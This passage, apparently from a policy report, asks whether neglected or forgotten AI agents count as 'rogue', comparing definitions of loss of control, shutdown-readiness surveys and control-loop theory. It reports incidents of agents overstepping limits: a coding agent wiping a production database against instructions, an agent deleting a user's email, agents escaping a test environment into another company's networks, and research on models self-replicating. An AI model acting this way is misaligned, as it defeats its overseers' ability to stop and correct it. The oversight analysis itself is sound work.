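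### How many organisations could do it?

Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals for *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026). According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly, and 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's path from first instruction to outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before.

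Salt sells tools for detecting and stopping such behaviour, so it benefits commercially from these results. Most of the other 82.5% said they could intervene by hand or take the application offline. But a manual stop requires a person to notice the problem, and a neglected agent has no one watching it. The 17.5% is therefore the more relevant figure for these agents, though even an automatic stop has to recognise the behaviour as unexpected.

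Survey estimates of how quickly organizations can revoke a rogue agent's access vary widely. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) found that only 6% of 900 technology leaders could do so within an hour. Yet 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during an incident, so at least 52% had done it but still couldn't do it within an hour. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that 26% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes. Both companies sell products for controlling agents' access, and their surveys differ in respondents and wording, so neither number deserves much weight.

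In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 32% of more than 3,400 respondents thought they could halt an AI system within 60 minutes of a security incident, 7% said it would take longer, and 56% didn't know. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* adds that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly, so at least 20% thought they could halt a system within the hour without such a process. ISACA is a professional association that sells AI training and credentials, but not software to stop agents.

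### Could somebody else stop it within an hour?

A practical test of an agent is whether somebody other than its author could stop it within an hour without breaking something else. The test excludes the author, who is usually the person who has left, forgotten or lost interest. The one-hour limit is arbitrary. An hour's delay would be tolerable for the DN42 agent, which cost about $272 an hour on average (about $16,300 over 2.5 days), but it was far too long for Yue's inbox.

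Yue's agent passes if somebody is in the room with the Mac mini and knows what is running on it. That person could shut the computer down in a minute, though the agent's scheduled jobs could resume when the computer restarted. If Yue were abroad and the house were empty, the agent would probably not pass. She might be able to cut off its access to her email in the account settings, but nobody else could without her login.

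The contractor's agent, which remained active after a six-month job ended, passes if it has its own identity in the company's directory, because an administrator who knows which agent is causing trouble can disable it in minutes. It fails if it works through a shared account, because nobody could tell within the hour what else disabling the account would stop. If nobody knows that the agent exists, finding it will take most of the hour.

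The hourly job with the misplaced off switch is harder to judge. The developer stopped it with one command, but first had to work out which version was live, which would have taken someone new to the product longer. Someone with access to the AI provider's account could instead have revoked the job's key without knowing where the job ran. That would pass the test unless the rest of the product used the same key.

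It is better for owners to test whether they can still step in than to estimate it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost its access and is doing nothing. The article recommends testing agents together as well as singly, since a group can do things that individual tests miss. For neglected agents, someone who didn't build them should run the drill using only the written instructions.

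### When an agent could keep itself running

All three agents depend on somebody's computer, account and payments, so people can stop them at several points. An agent could prevent its owner from stepping in by copying itself to machines the owner doesn't control, or by paying for its own computing.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that some models could copy themselves to other machines in a test set-up when instructed to. The experiment did not examine whether models would try this unprompted, and nobody appears to have reported a neglected agent copying itself.

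An owner would lose the ability to step in only if the agent alone held the keys to both its wallet and its server account. Even if the agent paid its own bills, an owner with the wallet keys could empty the wallet, and the hosting company could switch off the server.

A neglected agent can keep running without any of these abilities. The contractor's agent would stop if an administrator disabled it. But if it had copied itself to machines outside the company, the copies would keep running, and even an attentive owner would have to find every one to stop them.

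## Should neglect alone count as going rogue?

Neglect alone should probably not count as going rogue, because "rogue" describes how an agent behaves. Neglect is still a partial loss of control for the people in charge of the agent. A forgotten agent that files the correct report every Friday is behaving well, but nobody would notice if it stopped.

A company told that it has a rogue agent will probably call in its security team, but a neglected agent may only need a new owner. Lawmakers have also begun to attach duties to loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report. If loss of control included every agent those companies had forgotten, most of the reports would be trivial.

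### What the definitions test

Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Most of the definitions depend on whether people can regain control, whether anybody is overseeing the system, or how the system behaves.

Two of the best-known definitions depend on whether people can regain control. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, covers advanced AI that operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The first International AI Safety Report, also from 2025, used nearly the same words. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the condition to regaining control being "either extremely costly or impossible".

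A neglected agent fails this test, because its owner can usually regain control by logging in. The newer wording excludes it more firmly. An owner who has no idea where the agent runs could, at a stretch, have "no clear path" to regaining control, but finding the agent would rarely be extremely costly. Even all neglected agents together might not meet the condition. Gravitee's rough total of 1.5 million unmonitored agents, spread over about 85,000 firms, comes to about 18 per firm. One person who needed a full day to find, check and stop each agent would finish a firm's share in less than a month.

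Other definitions depend on what people are able to do. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from the Institute for Security and Technology, in which the operator is "no longer able to prevent or constrain" unwanted outcomes or to return the system to an earlier safe state. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An inattentive owner still has these abilities, so neglect meets neither definition on a plain reading.

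The meaning of "reliably" is arguable. Stix and colleagues suggest that the EU wording could already cover an AI system that cheats on a test, because the user can't reliably direct it to do the task. By similar reasoning, an owner who has to be reminded that an agent exists can't reliably shut it down. But the code is about models, and a provider can still shut down a model even if one customer has forgotten an agent that uses it.

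Definitions based on oversight make it easier to count neglect as going rogue. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A neglected agent that does damage fits the first part of this description, since an absent owner constrains nothing, but nearly all such agents fail the second part because the damage they do is not potentially catastrophic.

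Stix and colleagues quote METR, which evaluates AI models, as referring more loosely to AI systems that operate "beyond human oversight". Taken alone, those words cover any neglected agent that is running, including one that does exactly what its owner asked.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also starts from the loss of meaningful oversight, but attributes it to agents whose workings are opaque to their supervisors. A neglected agent may be completely transparent, logging every action in plain English, and still lack oversight because nobody reads the log.

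The third kind of definition is based on what the agent does. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists "Rogue Agents" as a risk and summarises it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Its example is a failure at the coding platform Replit, apparently the one Stix and colleagues describe, in which a coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions not to change anything. These criteria don't depend on whether the owner is watching. OWASP has a separate list for non-human identities, which covers the accounts that departed staff leave behind.

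A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US in 2025 has a longer list of behaviours. It treats an AI system as out of control if, for instance, the system acts contrary to its instructions, pursues goals its operators did not intend, or subverts a shutdown mechanism. One item is enough, so a closely watched agent that ignored one instruction could count, while a forgotten agent that followed all its instructions would not. The list ends with unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". If that phrase applies to every item, the bill covers far less.

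One item on the bill's list, systems operating "beyond the scope intended" by their designers or operators, could cover neglect. Suppose a company ends a promotion, but its agent keeps emailing discount codes. The agent is within scope if "intended" refers to what the company wanted when someone wrote the instructions, but if it refers to what the company wants now, the agent went out of control when the promotion ended, even though the agent itself had not changed.

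### Active and passive loss of control

Some researchers divide loss of control into active and passive forms. In the active form, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers. In the passive form, the system doesn't resist, and control lapses because of what people do. The passive form seems to describe neglect, but published summaries of it differ in what they include.

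*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest version, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight "for a variety of reasons". Forgetting is one such reason, so this wording covers forgotten agents as well as orphaned and abandoned ones.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrower version, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure and strong trust in its judgement. The decisions then become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is impractical or impossible. Both groups credit the first International AI Safety Report with the idea. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, is closer to the narrower version and ties passive loss of control to the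 broad adoption of AI and "over-reliance" on it for decisions and other important functions in society.

On the narrow version, forgetting an agent is close to the opposite of passive loss. People who over-rely on an AI system use its output constantly, whereas nobody may be using the output of a forgotten agent. If a hospital had let AI plan its staff rotas for ten years, it could not suddenly switch the system off, because nobody would remember how to plan a rota. If it switched off a forgotten agent, in most cases nobody would notice.

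Over-reliance can turn into neglect, though. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, and concluded that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority unintentionally. A manager might read every summary in January, skim them in March, and by June have a filter that moves them to a folder. The study reports what experts believe and doesn't measure how often this happens. Over-reliance also explains only some neglect, since a resignation or a cancelled project can orphan an agent that nobody trusted too much.

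Researchers have studied passive loss of control much less than active loss. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies but left passive loss out of their analysis, and the chapter by Bengio and colleagues concentrates on active loss. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) comes closer to covering neglect, with a category of "accidental" loss of control. Its examples are societies that become too dependent on AI, and groups of agents that interact too fast for people to follow or start coordinating in unplanned ways. They don't include a single forgotten agent, and the framework is limited to catastrophes.

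### A control loop that nobody is reading

Most of these definitions use the word "control" without defining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a person or organisation as in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do about it, and intervene.

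An owner who neglects an agent receives no information about it and so has no reason to decide to shut it off. The off switch goes unused even though it works. Chin and colleagues use the example of a truck driver who can barely see the road because the sun is in his eyes. His brakes and steering still work, so he can stop, but few people would say he is in control of the truck.

By this account, neglect is a failure of control, but it differs from what happened to Summer Yue. She could see her agent deleting emails and made a sound decision to stop it, but she couldn't do so from her phone and had to get to her computer.

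A sensing failure can also be partial. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that took the temperature once a year would not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater. The right interval depends on how fast things can go wrong. Weekly checks would have been far too infrequent for the DN42 agent, but more than enough for one that drafts a quarterly report. The damage an agent could do between checks is therefore a better measure of neglect than the number of days since the last login.

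Even a short sensing failure can be enough for a loss of control. Chin and colleagues cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice crystals temporarily blocked its airspeed sensors, causing unreliable readings. The crew eventually lost control of the aircraft completely. But the blocked sensors and the loss of the aircraft were separate events, and people usually mean the second when they talk about losing control.

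Barrett and colleagues distinguish losing control of a system from the weaknesses that can cause the loss. They borrow a method from safety engineering in which control is lost when a system goes outside set limits, called safety constraints. A weakness in the control loop, such as a missing sensor, is one possible cause. In those terms, a forgotten agent that keeps to its task has a serious fault in its control system but is not yet out of control. This seems more accurate than calling the agent either "rogue" or "fine".

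Chin and colleagues add that control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A company can lose track of one contractor's agent and still control its business, while the customer whose details the agent is copying into an unprotected folder has no control at any level.

A person can also control a system without watching every part of it. In another of their examples, a shepherd with a dog controls the herd without directing each sheep. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that limits a person sets on an agent in advance can be a form of human oversight, including tripwires and uncertainty thresholds that hand a decision back to a person. If that is right, an agent with a spending cap and an expiry date is still under some oversight, even if its owner hasn't looked at it in months.

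This works for limits that stop the agent automatically, but not for limits that only alert someone, because an alert emailed to a departed employee leaves the agent running. The paper treats advance limits as an extension of ordinary oversight, not a replacement for it, which suggests that somebody still has to be there when a limit is reached.

### Lost radiation sources and feral animals

Other industries use "loss of control" in ways that bear on neglect. Stix and colleagues found that in nuclear regulation the term can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, but also the loss of a licensed radioactive source. A mislaid source emits radiation just as it did in its locked cabinet, but it is dangerous because nobody is supervising it and the people near it don't know it's there.

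A forgotten agent with a working key is in a similar position, so this is perhaps the best precedent for calling neglect a loss of control. It does not support the word "rogue", because the regulator's term describes a failure by the licence holder rather than misbehaviour by the source. Stix and colleagues concluded that definitions from other industries were too varied to settle the question for AI, partly because those industries have not had to deal with a technology that might itself drive the loss of control.

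The design fiction *Agent Inheritance Protocol* compares ownerless blockchain agents to feral animals. It calls them "feralized" because they keep their abilities and income but no longer have anybody to answer for them. Without an owner, nobody detects or corrects changes in an agent's behaviour, so the changes add up. Markets and other agents then shape what it does, and whatever earns enough to pay for its computing survives. Eventually the owner's original goal no longer describes the agent.

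The comparison is useful because feral animals do harm without malfunctioning. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States through normal hunting, according to a study the paper cites. An agent that emails expired discount codes to customers is also working properly.

Most neglected agents are not feral, however, because somebody still owns them. They are more like a dog whose owner has left the gate open. Under the wildlife law that the paper describes, owners are responsible for harm their animals cause, but nobody is responsible for harm caused by feral animals. Laws against abandonment discourage owners from letting their animals become feral. If neglect ended an owner's responsibility, owners would have an incentive to neglect what they own.

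### Rogue but not sovereign

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball distinguishes two further conditions, being rogue and being "sovereign". His example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and entered the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human knew of it or approved it. Ball calls the agents rogue but not sovereign, because the models kept running on OpenAI's computers and somebody could ultimately have shut them down.

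A sovereign agent, as Ball uses the term, pays for its own computing and doesn't run in any single place where a person could switch it off. He draws on work by the computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors, who list four characteristics: the agent decides what to do, obtains its own resources, can move between providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools. Ball thinks such agents are inevitable and says he has met people who plan to release them.

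A neglected agent is usually neither rogue nor sovereign. It follows old instructions on its owner's server, at its owner's expense. It can become rogue if its behaviour changes. The owner's absence makes that change harder to catch but doesn't cause it, and doesn't make the agent sovereign as long as somebody else is paying.

A person who deliberately sets up an agent so that nobody can stop it, and then walks away, is harder to excuse than one who forgets that an agent is running.

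### The case for counting neglect

The owner's state of mind makes little difference to the people an agent harms. A shop that receives the wrong order every week loses the same money whether the agent escaped from its owner or its owner moved to another department, and the same is true of the harm to someone defamed in a blog post. Anyone who defines "rogue" by the effects on outsiders has good reason to include neglected agents that do harm.

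One reason to distinguish neglect from going rogue is that they call for different responses. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, and escalating measures against an AI system that is working to undermine control, because such a system can adapt to each countermeasure. His framework concerns disasters, but the reasoning also applies to a small company. Someone dealing with a neglected agent needs to find the person who can turn it off, but if the agent resists shutdown, they also have to plan for the possibility that the first attempt fails.

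At first, an outsider can't tell whether an agent is merely neglected or has gone rogue. If it is causing trouble, it is reasonable to block it and treat it as uncontrolled until somebody takes responsibility for it, but this precaution doesn't settle whether it has gone rogue.

Another argument is that the power to stop an agent protects nobody if the owner never checks on it. The stricter definition of control that Rosenbacke and colleagues use supports this. If control only required that somebody could have stopped the agent, there would have been no loss of control on any day of Albergotti's holiday, even as the charges accumulated.

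This is the better of the two arguments, but it overlooks that an unused power can come back into use. A phone call may be enough to remind an owner to act, but it can't help if nobody holds the key. How useful the power is to outsiders depends on whether they can reach the person who has it. Matplotlib's maintainers could not reach the agent's anonymous operator for six days, so the operator's power was no use to them during that time. Most definitions treat an agent with a working contact address the same as one without.

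There is also a case for counting neglect as an early warning. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution has legitimately deployed and that gradually exceeds its intended role. They consider the second more urgent to monitor because agents already have the abilities it requires. Neglect would give this drift time to develop. But a warning is useful because it comes before the event, and calling neglect itself "going rogue" would make it harder to say that a neglected agent had since gone rogue.

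### The case against counting it

Someone with the password can usually stop a neglected agent by logging in, so it is odd to describe that agent as beyond control. But owners often lose the password or lose track of where the agent runs. Those losses, more than the neglect that led to them, should move an agent into a more serious category.

A second objection is that the label would cover many harmless programs. Most of the agents in the Arrakis data were dormant, and most of the chatbots in Token Security's data had never been used, so a survey that counted every neglected agent as rogue would consist largely of abandoned attempts to build an assistant. By the same standard, a backup script that has run unattended for nine years would also be rogue.

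Stix and colleagues warn that the lack of a workable definition could encourage "crying wolf". They sort cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. Their lowest category, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain, up to a threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic damage. Nearly every known case of neglect belongs at the very bottom of that category. Albergotti's bill, for example, was about one three-millionth of the threshold.

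Supporters of a broad label could narrow it to neglected agents that can send messages, spend money or change records. That would exclude most of the harmless ones and help a company decide which of the rest to check first. But the definition would then depend mostly on an agent's permissions, so supporters would be conceding that neglect alone does not count as going rogue.

Requiring real-time monitoring would be an even stricter test. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, and acknowledges that this can be expensive and can defeat the purpose of having an agent. If failing that standard made an agent rogue, an agent that worked overnight would count as rogue even if its owner diligently read its log every morning.

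The remaining objection is that "the agent went rogue" blames the agent and leaves out the person who gave it a permanent key and no end date. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises regulators for a related habit, which it calls "definitional anthropomorphism". It argues that if regulators describe agents as reasoning and deciding, they will try to govern the machine's judgement calls and neglect the code, permissions and access controls that people set.

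The paper takes this criticism too far when it says that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its prompt, its permissions and the software around it. The agents that entered Hugging Face's networks went well outside the boundaries that OpenAI had built. Replying that those boundaries were inadequate would mean that no agent's behaviour could count against the claim. The criticism is much stronger for neglected agents. Their owners chose the trigger, the access and the model, then stopped checking, and those choices usually explain the harm at least as well as any decision by the machine.

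### What the owner has to do

European law already treats inattention as the owner's failure in some cases. The EU AI Act calls a person or organisation that uses an AI system in a professional capacity a "deployer", which will usually be the same party as the operator. Article 26 sets out duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, education and credit scoring. Deployers must:

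- assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it;
- monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions;
- suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk of the kind the Act describes;
- keep the logs it generates automatically, where those are under their control, for at least six months.

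Under these rules, a company that forgot about an agent screening job applicants would be in breach because nobody was monitoring it, even if every decision were fair and nobody called the agent rogue. Setting limits in advance would only partly help. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that such limits are compatible with Article 14 of the Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. The deployer has a separate duty to monitor the agent.

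These duties would not cover most of the agents in this report. A sales assistant or an agent that tidies a calendar is unlikely to be high-risk, and the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act originally set the start date at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A deployer would need to check the current timetable.

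### Five cases

The table applies the three kinds of test and the control loop to five agents. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's wording for recovery and METR's phrase for oversight.

| Case | Is control extremely costly or impossible to regain? | Is the agent operating beyond human oversight? | Is it misbehaving, by OWASP's description or the Senate bill? | What failed in the control loop? |
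|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten agent doing its task correctly | No | Yes | No | Sensing |
| Dormant agent | No | Not until it runs | No | Sensing, though there is little to see |
| Albergotti's loop | No | Yes, while he was away | Not by OWASP's; arguably by the bill's | Sensing |
| Yue's inbox | No | No, she was watching | Yes by the bill's; doubtful by OWASP's | Intervention, for a few minutes |
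| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Yes, until somebody noticed | Yes | Sensing, after the test environment failed to contain the agents |

The recovery test counts none of these cases as going rogue. That seems right for the forgotten agent, but the test also excludes the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents never left OpenAI's computers. Bengio and colleagues intend this, since they reserve the term for severe scenarios and treat today's misbehaviour as a reliability problem. The test is useful for planning against disasters but doesn't much help a company decide which of its agents to worry about.

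METR's phrase, oddly, covers an agent that is doing its job but leaves out Yue's, which was deleting her email as she watched. RAND's wording fits Yue's agent slightly better, since oversight did fail to constrain it, but the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

Judging an agent by its behaviour comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "rogue". By that test, the Hugging Face break-in clearly counts. Yue's inbox also counts, but less clearly, because her agent had lost the instruction to wait and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. A forgotten agent that does its work does not count.

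Albergotti's loop is the hardest case to classify. The agent was trying to follow his request, but it was stuck and not making the progress he wanted on his project. Under the bill, it arguably acted contrary to its instructions. But calling it rogue would suggest that the agent is what needs fixing, when a spending limit or a glance at the account would have ended the loop on the first day.

Only the dormant agent's answers could all change while its owner and instructions stay the same. If a stranger finds its unsecured trigger and gets it to copy the customer database, the agent is operating beyond its owner's oversight and outside its intended scope, though "hijacked" would still be a better word for it than "rogue".
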